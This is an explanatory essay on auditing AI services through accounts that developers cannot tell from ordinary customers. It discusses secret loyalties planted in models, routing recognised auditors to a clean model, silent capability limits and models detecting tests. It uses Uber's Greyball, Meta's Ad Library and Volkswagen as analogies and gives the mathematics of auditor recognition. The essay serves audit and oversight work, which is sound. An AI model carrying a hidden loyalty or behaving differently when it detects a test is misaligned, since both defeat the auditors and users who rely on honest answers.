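# Keeping auditor accounts indistinguishable from ordinary users of AI services

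## Why an audit of an AI service may need ordinary accounts

An audit of an AI service is an outside check on whether its answers are accurate, lawful, even-handed, or in line with what the developer has promised. Regulators, academics and journalists all run such audits, and European law increasingly requires them. Because outsiders seldom get to see the model, many audits consist of sending questions and studying the answers. This works only if auditors receive the same answers that customers would. But the developer controls what each account receives, so auditors can receive different answers without noticing. One safeguard is to test through accounts that the developer cannot tell apart from those of ordinary customers.

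### What lies between a user and a model

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one text into another. Customers reach it in two main ways. A chat subscription gives a person a website or app to type into. An API (application programming interface) account gives a programmer a key that lets their own software send text to the model and get text back, usually for a fee per unit of text.

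Neither the chat app nor the API connects users directly to the model's weights. Before the user's message, the model reads a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer writes for the chat app and the programmer usually writes for software built on the API. Routing software picks which model, or which copy of a model, will answer. Filters, often smaller models called classifiers, read the request or the answer and may block it or hand it to a different model. All of this is ordinary code on the developer's servers, and each request is tied to an account so that the developer knows whom to bill. It is therefore easy to write a rule that treats some accounts differently from the rest. Developers also have commercial and legal reasons to write such rules, such as offering paid tiers, complying with regional law, and releasing features to a few customers first.

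Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much these layers can change what different customers get. The two products have the same weights, but Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 is open to the public and has classifiers that watch for cybersecurity and biology, among other topics. When the cybersecurity classifier fires, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and Mythos 5 scores far higher. The card also reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and that Anthropic largely addressed this by editing the system prompt of its chat site, claude.ai. Programmers who supply their own system prompt through the API presumably don't get that fix.

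Anthropic published those differences, but others may go unannounced. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which is about auditing model substitution, points out that because top models are expensive to run, a provider may be tempted to quietly serve a cheaper or compressed one. A provider may also reroute traffic because the better model is overloaded. Customers have little information they can use to check which model they are getting. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers (seven that develop models and six that host them) and found none whose documents let an outsider trace a published safety evaluation all the way to the system now answering customers.

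An auditor has to worry about differences between accounts that exist because one of them belongs to an auditor. A difference between two accounts is not in itself evidence of bad faith.

### Recognition and differential serving

An auditor account is an account that someone uses to test an AI service without telling the developer about the test. The holder can be a real customer using their own name and payment card. Covert sampling means collecting the service's answers through auditor accounts. A declared channel is access that the developer knows an auditor is using, such as an endpoint set up for the audit. A probe is a query whose answer the audit will analyse.

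Recognition means the developer classifies an account as an auditor's, rightly or wrongly. It is based on signals, which are any recorded features of an account or its traffic that make recognition more or less likely. Differential serving means giving some accounts a different model, instructions or filters from others.

A developer spoils an audit only if it both recognises the auditor and treats it differently as a result, so recognition alone does not affect the findings. If a developer serves its customers differently but has not recognised the auditor, the auditor gets the same service as any other customer of the same kind, which is what the auditor wants. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposed method for checking which model a coding service runs, builds this distinction into its assumptions. It assumes that an honest provider keeps to one authorised configuration for the whole audit, while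 a dishonest one may use a substitute for some or all sessions and may adapt to the auditor.

A model can also detect a test on its own, from the wording of the questions. Anthropic reports significant rates of this "evaluation awareness" in Mythos 5. This is a separate problem from recognition, in which the company identifies an auditor from account records that the model may never see.

### The case of a hidden loyalty

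In many audits, the stakes of the auditor being recognized are moderate, because the result is that a company looks somewhat fairer or more capable than it is. The stakes are much higher when an audit tests for a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines this as a disposition deliberately instilled in a model to advance a particular actor's interests and hidden from auditors, operators and users. The paper calls that actor the principal, which might be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company itself.

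The position paper mentions one deployed frontier model that consulted a specific individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though such behaviour can arise without anyone planting it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish cruder tampering, such as a political slant or a backdoor opened by a trigger phrase, from sophisticated loyalties, in which the model schemes for its principal across many situations without a trigger. They consider trigger-phrase backdoors already feasible. They think current models lack the situational awareness and agency that sophisticated loyalties require, but may acquire them in the near future.

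How much an auditor gains from testing covertly depends on who planted the secret loyalty in the model. If a foreign intelligence service did it by poisoning the training data, the developer is a victim too and has no reason to shield the model from inspection. Auditors and customers reach the same compromised weights, so a declared test is about as good as a covert one. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, ranks a loyalty planted by the company's own leaders as the greater danger. Leaders within AI projects are the people best placed to make a model loyal to themselves, especially if AI systems have replaced the employees who might have noticed. Those leaders would also control the routing, so they could send every known auditor to a clean model trained without the loyalty. Even well-chosen questions would then fail to reveal the loyalty, because the compromised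 model would never receive them.

This scenario is hypothetical, but an episode in June 2026 showed that the techniques it needs already exist. The first version of the Fable 5 system card disclosed that the service would deliberately weaken its help with certain requests about building frontier AI models. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic would alter the prompt, use steering vectors (which shift the model's internal activations) or apply a light form of extra training, without switching to another model. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly within hours, and Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for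 hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* quotes the replacement policy, under which flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and, on the API, return a reason for the refusal.

The trigger was the topic of the request, whoever sent it, and Anthropic had disclosed the practice, if only in a paragraph of a 319-page document, so this was not a case of a company deceiving its auditors. But the episode does show that a developer can degrade answers selectively and silently in a product on general release. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a company could apply hidden changes of this kind to a demographic group, a political party or a single person, and could introduce or reverse them quickly, with far less risk of discovery than if it had altered the model's training. A company could target an auditor in the same way. Favouritism towards a principal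 also need not be trained into the model's weights, since a few hidden instructions added when the model answers might produce much the same output.

### One declared channel certifies only itself

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, describes the general problem. Fairwashing means appearing fair only while under audit. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the system's inputs and outputs. The paper considers a platform that makes yes-or-no decisions about people and a regulator that wants to know whether the platform accepts one group much less often than another. The law requires the platform to provide an audit API, a query interface for the regulator.

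The platform can see the regulator's queries and knows what figure the regulator will calculate from the answers. If its real model would pass, the platform has no reason to cheat and lets that model answer. If the real model would fail, the platform looks for a set of answers that would pass. Such a set exists unless the test fails every possible platform, including honest ones. The platform returns those answers, and the regulator calculates a passing figure while customers continue to use the failing model. The platform can also make the false answers consistent with one another, so the regulator cannot detect the substitution from the answers. The paper concludes that such an audit establishes "the compliance of the interface, not the platform". Extra queries do not help, because the same substitute model answers them all.

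A company may guess that a regulator is measuring acceptance rates, but it can hardly foresee everything an auditor might want from a chatbot. It can still cheat by connecting the auditor to a model that behaves well in general, because that model will handle unexpected questions by itself. Cheating is risky, since employees talk and fines can be large, but this argument is about what an auditor could detect from the answers alone, not how many companies cheat. In *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) think it is no longer realistic to assume that a platform will never try to game its audit. They cite the diesel scandal, in which cars cut their emissions when they detected a test. Uber's Greyball tool and Meta's Ad Library are more recent examples from software companies.

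An auditor can check a platform's answers against a second source that the platform does not control. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose using the public interface, the site or app that users see. Researchers had already made such comparisons informally. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, they found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface, which the API's output alone would not have revealed. Deceit is only one possible explanation for such discrepancies. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) collects cases in which the data that platforms shared with researchers contained errors or did not match what users experienced, and one in which the algorithm changed without notice halfway through a study.

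The proposal requires that the platform not manipulate the public interface to target the auditor. If the company recognises the auditor's accounts there, it can send them the same stand-in that answers on the audit API. The two sources will then agree, but their agreement will not be evidence that ordinary users get the same answers. The second channel is therefore useful only if the accounts go unrecognised.

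### Two methods for different questions

If the accounts go unrecognised, they show what ordinary users with that type of account received for those probes on those dates. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports that DeepSeek V3 behaved differently depending on the endpoint that served it, and that answers from a single deployment varied with the language of the question. A sample from English-language chat subscriptions is therefore weak evidence about the API or about users who write in Turkish.

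Covert sampling can show that a service keeps recommending one company's products, but not why. The cause could be a planted loyalty, a line in the system prompt, or merely a skew in the training data, and the answers may look the same in each case.

An ordinary account also cannot show what a model would do under a trigger that nobody tried. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts security flaws only when it detects signs of an American software environment, perhaps together with a second cue such as a particular company's name. An auditor who never sends those cues would get sound code, as most customers do, so even a representative sample would miss the danger. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tests such conditional loyalties. Unrecognised accounts stop a developer from hiding a loyalty by giving auditors a different model, but they don't help auditors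 find a loyalty that is dormant in nearly every conversation.

Declared access allows some tests that covert sampling does not. An auditor who has the weights can search the model's internals for signs of tampering, which no customer account allows. A declared tester can also work with the safeguards off. Anthropic's own evaluations cover both conditions, using Mythos 5 to measure what the underlying model can do and Fable 5 to measure what the general user gets. Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could have reached that judgement from a public account, where classifiers intervene.

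Declared access makes an auditor dependent on the company. According to Le Merrer and Tredan, access to the weights makes an audit more efficient, but it ties the method to one model and makes the auditor rely on what the company chooses to disclose. Each thing the auditor takes on trust gives the company another opportunity for manipulation. They want outside enforcement to back any such disclosure, such as legal procedures to obtain data from the company's servers. An auditor who has examined a set of weights and found no problems still has to check whether customers are using those weights, under what instructions, and behind which filters. Answers collected through customers' accounts are direct evidence about this, as long as the developer did not know whose accounts they were.

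## Companies that recognised their inspectors

Two cases from outside the AI industry show what can happen when a company knows whose account it is serving, or can guess what an inspector will ask. In 2014 Uber tagged the accounts of city officials in Portland, Oregon, and refused them rides. A decade later, according to internal company documents, staff at Meta worked out which search terms Japanese regulators were using in its public ad database and removed scam ads from the results. Neither case is evidence that any AI developer has done the same to an auditor, but there are detailed records of what each company looked for and what it did next.

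### How Uber picked out officials

When Uber expanded its ride-hailing service to new cities in the early 2010s, it often started without a permit, and city inspectors gathered evidence by posing as passengers. Uber used software called Greyball to prevent inspectors from getting rides. The New York Times exposed Greyball on 3 March 2017 in "How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide", drawing on documents and interviews with current and former employees. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Greyball was part of a larger programme called VTOS, short for "violation of terms of service", which Uber created to shut out people it thought were misusing the app. The programme began as early as 2014, and Uber's general counsel approved Greyball.

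The Times described the signals Uber used to recognise inspectors. Uber staff drew a boundary on the map around government offices and watched for people inside it who kept opening and closing the app. They also checked payment cards, since a card from a police credit union suggested that the user was an officer. Inspectors planning a large operation sometimes bought dozens of phones to open new accounts. Agencies on small budgets tended to buy the cheapest models, so Uber employees went to local electronics shops and looked up those models' device numbers. If they were still unsure, they searched for the person on social media. A Reuters report in Fortune (2017) names two of the same signals: requests made near enforcement agencies, and credit cards that Uber believed belonged to government workers.

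Many ordinary passengers work near a city hall or carry a cheap phone, so Uber presumably either combined several signals or accepted some mistakes. Inspectors bought cheap phones to avoid recognition, but they tended to buy the same few models, so carrying one became a sign that a passenger might be an inspector.

Once Uber had decided that an account belonged to an official, it tagged the account. *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news* (2017), a blog post from the Portland City Auditor, whose office reviews the city's agencies, summarises the Times's report that the official then saw either "ghost cars" in a fake copy of the app or a false message that no cars were available. Uber could also ignore or cancel the official's request.

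None of this required much special technology. Sullivan (2017), in *An update on “greyballing”*, explained on Uber's behalf that the technology hides the standard view of the app from individual riders and shows them a different one. Uber had also used it for employees' tests of new features, marketing promotions and fraud prevention. One of Uber's lawyers told Portland that the same technology could show the cars on the map in the colours of a local sports team, according to the Portland Mercury, a local newspaper. A company that can already vary its service by account needs only a list of inspectors' accounts to start deceiving them. AI developers have the same ability, since they already route and filter requests by account.

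### What happened in Portland

Uber began operating in Portland in December 2014 without a permit. On Friday 5 December, a regulatory specialist from the transportation bureau went to a downtown concert hall and hailed an Uber four times between 5.15 and 5.45 pm. Each time, the app booked a ride and the driver then cancelled. The specialist described this in a sworn affidavit, which the city filed in court when it sought an order to stop the service.

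So the city had a written record of Greyball at work from the start, but did not recognise it. Four cancellations in half an hour were odd, but unreliable drivers at a new service might also have caused them. The specialist had no ordinary passenger's account to compare with, and nothing on the screen showed that the account was tagged. The Times reported the explanation more than two years later.

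The mayor and the transportation commissioner then ordered an inquiry. Uber's lawyers sent a reply that the city considered incomplete. In a second letter, on 21 April 2017, the company admitted tagging 17 rider accounts between 5 and 19 December 2014. The Portland Bureau of Transportation reports that 16 of those accounts belonged to government officials. It does not identify the owner of the other account, who could have been an ordinary passenger whom Uber misidentified or an official whom the city failed to trace.

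The tags affected 29 ride requests, 26 of which came from a single account, according to the Portland Mercury. Tagging that one account was therefore enough to spoil nearly all of the evidence the officials were trying to collect. Only three of the 17 tagged account holders had asked for a ride and been refused. Uber's own records show no refused rides for the other 14, so it probably did not identify them from a pattern of failed requests.

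Uber stopped serving Portland on 21 December 2014 under an agreement that ended the first round of litigation. It left the tags on officials' accounts until 24 April 2015, the day it returned under a city pilot scheme. If Uber had not removed them, an official who returned to the app after four months away would still have had a marked account.

These counts all come from Uber, and the city had no independent way to confirm that there were no more than the 17 accounts and 29 requests the company admitted to. The bureau described Uber's cooperation as partial and said its failure to comply raised doubts about whether it could be a trustworthy partner. Commissioner Dan Saltzman said he would ask the city council to approve a subpoena for Uber's Greyball "playbook" and any algorithm behind it.

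Officials elsewhere had similar suspicions. The bureau surveyed 60 American agencies, and 17 replied. Seven had suspected a ride-hailing company of using Greyball or something like it, and four said they had evidence. Agencies with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the practice was. One agency had only an impression that drivers took twice as long to arrive for undercover inspectors. Such a delay is harder to spot than a refusal, because the inspector still gets a ride and has no reason to think that other passengers wait half as long.

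### Uber's defence

Uber first said that the programme turned away people who broke its terms of service, including people who meant to harm drivers, competitors who wanted to disrupt the business, and "opponents who collude with officials on secret 'stings' meant to entrap drivers". Its lawyer later told Portland that the company had been "deeply concerned that its driver partners would be penalized financially" for working without a permit.

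Some riders are dangerous, but the account holders in Portland were overwhelmingly officials. Drivers did face penalties, but protecting them from legal fines is a motive for evading inspection and does not show that Uber was doing something else.

On 8 March 2017, five days after the Times article, Uber's chief security officer, Sullivan, said of the tool that the company was "expressly prohibiting its use to target action by local regulators going forward". He added that the ban would take some time to enforce fully because of how Uber's systems were set up. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, pointed out that the statement never explicitly acknowledged that targeting regulators had been Uber's policy. That May, Fortune's *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (2017) reported that federal prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation into the tool.

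The ban restricted what employees could use the software for but did not remove it. An outsider looking at the app could not have told whether the company kept this promise.

### Whether Portland could have caught it

The Portland City Auditor came close to predicting the problem in *Transportation Network Companies and Taxicabs* (2016), published five months before the Times article. The city's transportation bureau was making about 150 surprise inspections of drivers a month, some by officers who posed as customers. Some drivers and a taxi dispatcher had recognised the officers from earlier visits. The bureau took some steps to disguise its inspections, but the auditor warned that it had "no assurance against company-level evasion". A company that knew a ride request came from an inspector could send one of its better drivers and cars.

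Sending a recognised inspector a specially chosen driver is subtler than refusing the ride. The inspector checks the documents and tyres and records a pass, so the city ends up with reassuring figures about drivers most passengers never meet.

In 2017 the bureau looked for signs of this in its own records. On the street, its officers hailed cars through the app, so a company could have recognised their accounts. At the airport, drivers waited in a holding lot, and officers walked up to them without using the app. A company could therefore send its best drivers to known officers on the street but not in the lot. If it did, the drivers inspected on the street should have done better than those inspected at the airport.

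The bureau drew on more than 3,500 inspections of taxis and ride-hailing cars from April 2015 to early March 2017. For Uber and its competitor Lyft, it compared street and airport inspections by how often drivers failed, which items they failed on, their ages and their time with the company. It found no marked difference between the two, and no sign in customers' complaints that either company had blocked riders by location. It concluded that it had no evidence of evasion after April 2015, but warned that this did not prove there had been none.

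The comparison is a good one because the airport checks bypass the only channel through which Uber could recognise an officer. It still has three weaknesses. Drivers who wait at an airport may differ from those who work downtown, which could hide a trick by Uber or look like one. Uber also said it kept no historical records of drivers' ratings, which would have been the most direct measure of whether officers were getting better drivers. Finally, the comparison covers only the period after the city legalised the service and forbade companies to block officials, when Uber had much less to gain from evasion than in December 2014.

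An auditor of an AI service cannot copy the airport checks exactly, because there is no equivalent of walking up to the driver. Questions from every account reach the model through the servers of its developer or of a company that hosts it.

### Meta and the searches it expected

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced the Ad Library in 2018 as a transparency tool. Anyone can search this public database by keyword for ads on Meta's platforms. On 31 December 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported how Meta had managed what regulators found there, drawing on internal documents that Meta staff wrote over four years. The corrected text appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a page of prize-winning work.

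In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about the many scam ads appearing, including investment frauds and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion and might reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Staff noticed that the regulators were using Ad Library searches as a "simple test" of how well Meta was dealing with scams.

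Meta removed scam ads in Japan more aggressively, but it also targeted the searches people used to find them. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. In the documents, they said the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, a memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. A legislator from the governing party told a local outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Meta staff cited his remark as a sign of success. Japan did not impose the verification rule, but the report does not establish that the cleaner search results were the reason.

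Meta then added the tactic to what the documents call a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, and used it in markets including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff built lists of keywords for each country that were "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which left out ads it had already blocked. Its systems rechecked every ad that appeared in a new search against the company's rules and could remove ads that had slipped through before, so a regulator's search could trigger the removal of the ads it found. Managers considered removing keyword search but decided against it because they worried about how regulators would react. Meta says it is not considering that step.

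Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading. He said that Meta also deletes those ads from its platforms, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms, and that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Blaze Media's *Meta accused of deleting scam ads to dodge government regulation* reports that Meta also disputes that the documents show a playbook for stalling regulators.

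This reply is right that deleting a scam ad stopped anyone from falling for it afterwards, whereas Uber's passengers gained nothing when Uber deceived an official. But it does not follow that the library's results still showed how common scams were. If 10,000 scam ads were running in a country and the regulators' usual searches found 300 of them, deleting those 300 would remove 3% of the scam ads but all of the ones the regulators could see. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater" for this reason.

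The fall in users' reports is better evidence because those reports don't depend on the regulators' keywords, but the figure is Meta's own and covers the whole world. Random samples of the ads people in Japan saw before and after the clean-up would be much stronger evidence, but Reuters reported none.

Regulators have since acted against the scam ads themselves. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (2026) covers preliminary findings that the European Commission issued in December 2026. The Commission noted that Meta had listed scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram, and that the risk had stayed largely the same. Meta rejects the findings and says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, catching 92% of them before any user complained. If the Commission is right about the risk, cleaner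 search results in Europe would have been a poor measure of it.

### The asker, the question and the test conditions

Uber recognised the person asking. Meta anticipated the question.

Every passenger asks Uber for the same thing, a car at a certain place, so an inspector could not have disguised the request. How Uber treated an official depended on the account. An official with a new, untagged account would have seen the real map and got a real ride, as long as Uber did not connect it to the old one.

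New accounts would not have helped the Japanese regulators. Meta could see which searches were popular and clean up the results for everybody, so it did not need to know which searches came from officials. A regulator, a journalist and an ordinary user who typed the same celebrity's name would all have got the same results. In the terms used for AI audits, Meta neither recognised an account nor engaged in differential serving. The results were genuine but a poor sample of the ads on the platform. A search that Meta had not foreseen would have given more representative results, even from an account registered in the regulator's own name.

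An auditor of an AI service has to guard against two kinds of evasion. A developer might recognise the auditor from account records, such as payment details, and give that account a different model. Or it might learn which questions an audit uses and correct the answers to those questions for every customer, while leaving similar questions alone. New accounts prevent only the first, and only if the developer cannot tell who opened them. To prevent the second, the auditor has to keep the developer from learning which questions the audit uses. An auditor who opens new accounts every year but reuses last year's published questions is still exposed to the second kind of evasion.

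Volkswagen's diesel cars are an example of a third type, in which the product detects the test conditions. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests. In the laboratory a car stands on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds, while its steering wheel hardly moves. The software used inputs such as steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and it switched the emissions controls fully on only when these matched a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software worked the same way whoever ran the test, and whether the car came from a dealer or a private owner. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The closest parallel in AI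 is evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested. Disguising the auditor's account does not prevent this if the questions still read like an exam.

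## How weak signals add up to recognition

Uber's staff could seldom be certain from one clue that a passenger was an inspector. A developer looking for the auditors of an AI service would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, with perhaps a hundred auditors among millions of customers. Simple arithmetic shows that a few weak clues together can still let the developer spoil an audit, even when nearly everyone it suspects is an ordinary customer.

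### Multiplying the odds

Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to auditors. Before the developer looks at any records, the odds that a given account is an auditor's, called the prior odds, are about 1 to 100,000.

Each signal then changes the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of auditor accounts that show the signal divided by the share of ordinary accounts that show it. If 60% of auditor accounts have some feature and 3% of ordinary accounts do, the ratio is 20. Bayes' theorem tells the developer to multiply the prior odds by this ratio and, if the signals are independent, to do so again for each further signal. With three signals of this strength, the result is:

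1/100,000 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 0.08

Odds of 0.08 to 1 mean a probability of 0.08/1.08, or about 7%. Counting accounts gives the same answer. About 22 of the 100 auditor accounts show all three signals (60% of 60% of 60%), and so do about 270 ordinary accounts (3% of 3% of 3% of 10 million). The developer has narrowed 10 million accounts down to about 292, of which about 22 belong to auditors.

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any signals of similar strength. After one signal, the chance that the account belongs to an auditor is 1 in 5,000, and after two it is 1 in 250. A third signal raises it to 7%, a fourth to 62%, and a fifth to 97%. An auditor with three tell-tale features is therefore much closer to exposure than the 7% suggests, and removing even one feature helps a great deal.

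### When the signals overlap

The multiplication above is right only if the signals are independent within each group. This means that an ordinary user who shows one signal is no more likely than other ordinary users to show the next, and the same is true for auditors. Real signals often overlap. Someone who works at a university may pay with a university card, connect through the university's network and use the service mainly in office hours. Once the developer knows about the card, the other two signals add little evidence.

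Suppose the first signal has a ratio of 20, the second multiplies the odds by only 3 among accounts that already show the first, and the third by only 2 among accounts that show both. The combined ratio is then 120 instead of 8,000, and the probability falls from 7% to about 1 in 800. A developer that multiplied 20 × 20 × 20 would overstate its evidence by a factor of 67 and mistake many professors for auditors.

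Overlap can also hurt the auditor. Writing to a chatbot in Finnish or in Thai is ordinary, so neither feature has a likelihood ratio much above 1, but very few people do both. An auditor who compares answers across languages from one account might therefore stand out even if each feature of the account looks ordinary. This makes checking features one at a time a poor test, particularly as software trained to classify accounts can look for revealing combinations.

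### A limit on every possible classifier

An auditor does not know which signals the developer looks at, so it helps to have a limit that holds whatever the developer does. The total variation distance provides one. Imagine sorting every possible account record into two piles in any way at all. For each way of sorting, compare the share of auditor accounts that land in the first pile with the share of ordinary accounts that do. The largest difference that any sorting can produce is the distance:

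TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Here A is the first pile, P(A) is the share of auditor accounts that fall in it, and Q(A) is the share of ordinary accounts that do. The distance runs from 0, when the two kinds of account look exactly alike, to 1, when no record could belong to both.

If a classifier flags the set of accounts A, its true-positive rate, the share of auditors it flags, is P(A), and its false-positive rate, the share of ordinary users it flags, is Q(A). No classifier's true-positive rate can therefore exceed its false-positive rate by more than the total variation distance between P and Q, which gives "indistinguishable" an exact meaning. If the distance is 0.1 and the developer accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it can catch at most 10.1% of the auditors.

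In the example with three independent signals, the distance is about 0.85. The rule that achieves this distance flags every account with at least one signal, catching 94 of the 100 auditors along with about 870,000 ordinary users. If the developer found this excessive, it could require two signals, which would flag 65 auditors and about 26,000 ordinary users. Because the distance doesn't account for how rare auditors are, a large distance does not mean the developer can be confident that any particular account belongs to an auditor. But a small distance does guarantee that most auditors escape any rule that flags few ordinary users.

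Auditors cannot directly measure how much their accounts differ from ordinary users' accounts, because they don't have those users' records. They could build a classifier from the data they can get, and if it separates the two groups, their accounts can be recognized. A failure to separate them is weaker evidence, because the developer has more records and may find a difference the auditors missed.

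### How exposure grows with each query

Even a tiny distance for a single query can add up over many queries. If an auditor's queries are independent draws from one distribution and an ordinary user's are independent draws from another, the distance over n queries is at most n times the distance for one. This bound follows from replacing the auditor's queries with ordinary ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the chance that a classifier flags the account by at most the single-query distance, so n replacements change it by at most n times that distance.

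If the distance is 0.01 per query, the total distance after 10 queries is at most 0.1. After 100 queries the limit is 1, the largest possible distance, so it guarantees nothing. How quickly the real distance grows towards this limit depends on how the auditor's queries differ from everyone else's. If 51% of an auditor's queries have some common feature, such as ending in a question mark, against 50% of everyone else's, the distance per query is 0.01. After 100 queries it is still only about 0.08, because ordinary variation between users hides most of the difference. If instead 1% of the auditor's queries contain a phrase that no customer ever uses, the distance per query is again 0.01, but after 100 queries it is about 0.63. Rare, distinctive mistakes are therefore far more dangerous to an auditor than slight differences in common habits, which would take roughly 10,000 queries to produce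 a similar distance.

A real customer's queries are not independent of one another. Someone who asks about tax law on Monday is more likely than most customers to ask about it on Tuesday. If an auditor account drew each question at random from all customers' questions, each query would look ordinary, but the account's history as a whole would look odd. Testing whether an auditor account blends in therefore requires comparing complete account histories.

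### Why a doubtful match is enough

A developer may be able to act on a 7% suspicion that an account belongs to an auditor, depending on what it would do to the accounts it suspects.

Suppose an AI service has 10 million ordinary users and 100 auditors, and the developer's classifier catches 80% of the auditors and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary users. It would flag 80 auditors and about 10,000 ordinary users, so more than 99% of the flagged accounts would belong to ordinary users. If each account pays $20 a month, banning them all would lose the developer about $200,000 a month and bring thousands of angry complaints. It would also warn the auditors that something about their accounts had drawn attention.

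If the developer instead quietly gives the flagged accounts clean answers, hardly any of this happens. With a secret loyalty, 10,000 customers get an honest assistant, and none has reason to complain. The people behind the loyalty lose 0.1% of their reach, but 80 of the 100 auditor accounts no longer receive the model they were meant to test. If the loyalty shows in 10% of answers to the auditor's probes, the auditor will still see it in 10% of answers to the 20 remaining accounts, but in only 2% of answers across the whole audit.

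The list contains about 125 ordinary users for every auditor. The developer therefore benefits from giving everyone on it clean answers if revealing its conduct to one auditor account would harm it more than giving up its influence over 125 customers. That is an easy choice for a company hiding a loyalty to its own leadership. A company that saves money by substituting a cheaper model faces a similar choice, since it would have to pay for the better model on only 0.1% of accounts.

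This calculation leaves out some drawbacks of silence. The developer has to maintain a second configuration, and the employees who run it might talk, as Uber's did. The wrongly flagged customers may also not be a random 0.1%, because the people who most resemble auditors are probably researchers, journalists and officials. A principal who particularly wanted to influence those groups would lose more than they would from a random 0.1%. But even with these drawbacks, the developer doesn't need to be sure about any individual account, so a company's inability to prove who an auditor is gives the auditor little protection.

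### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Developers already change what an account receives based on an uncertain score, and they acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI does this to protect minors. In January 2026 it began using a model to estimate whether each consumer ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers how long the account has existed, the times of day its holder is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. None of these signals proves anyone's age, since many adults also have new accounts, stay up late and ask about homework.

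When the model predicts that an account may be a minor's, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence and sexual or violent role play, and it may limit some features. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave at registration. It can also change, so an account that has had the adult version for months may move to the teenage one. When OpenAI is not confident about a user's age, it chooses the safer version, accepting that it will misclassify some adults to miss fewer teenagers.

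OpenAI admits that its age prediction "is not perfect". It notifies the holder of a reclassified account by email and with a prompt, and lets them prove their age with a selfie or identity document through an outside company, Persona. After that, OpenAI stops predicting the account's age.

Neither page gives an error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. The rate of the opposite error, adults mistaken for minors, would be more useful to an auditor. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports such errors, but complaints from individual users can't show how common they are.

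The system can distort an audit even though it has nothing to do with auditors. If it moves an adult tester's account to the teenage version, the tester will get different answers on sensitive subjects than other adults get, and might wrongly suspect the developer of hiding something. ChatGPT shows the account's current age category in its settings, so a tester can record it with each batch of answers.

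### Rerouting suspicious requests

OpenAI's safeguards against hacking are closer to what an auditor fears, because they can change which model answers. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes these safeguards for a coding model released that February. A fast classifier picked out anything related to cybersecurity, and a second, slower model judged whether the content was harmful or close to it. OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to keep a running tally of risk for each account.

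According to the card, the second model caught 77.8% of risky user prompts (its recall), and 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were actually risky (its precision). On the coding model's responses, its recall was 88.8% and its precision was 24.1%. So about three in five flagged prompts and three in four flagged responses were false alarms. OpenAI says it chose to catch as much dangerous activity as possible, even though this sometimes blocks low-risk use.

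These numbers come from a deliberately hard test, made up of borderline cases and of attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so they aren't error rates for ordinary customers. Precision for ordinary customers could be higher or lower. Everyday requests are easier to judge, which should raise it, but dangerous requests are much rarer among them, which should lower it, just as the rarity of auditors makes them hard to find among 10 million accounts. The figures also concern single messages, whereas OpenAI restricted whole accounts.

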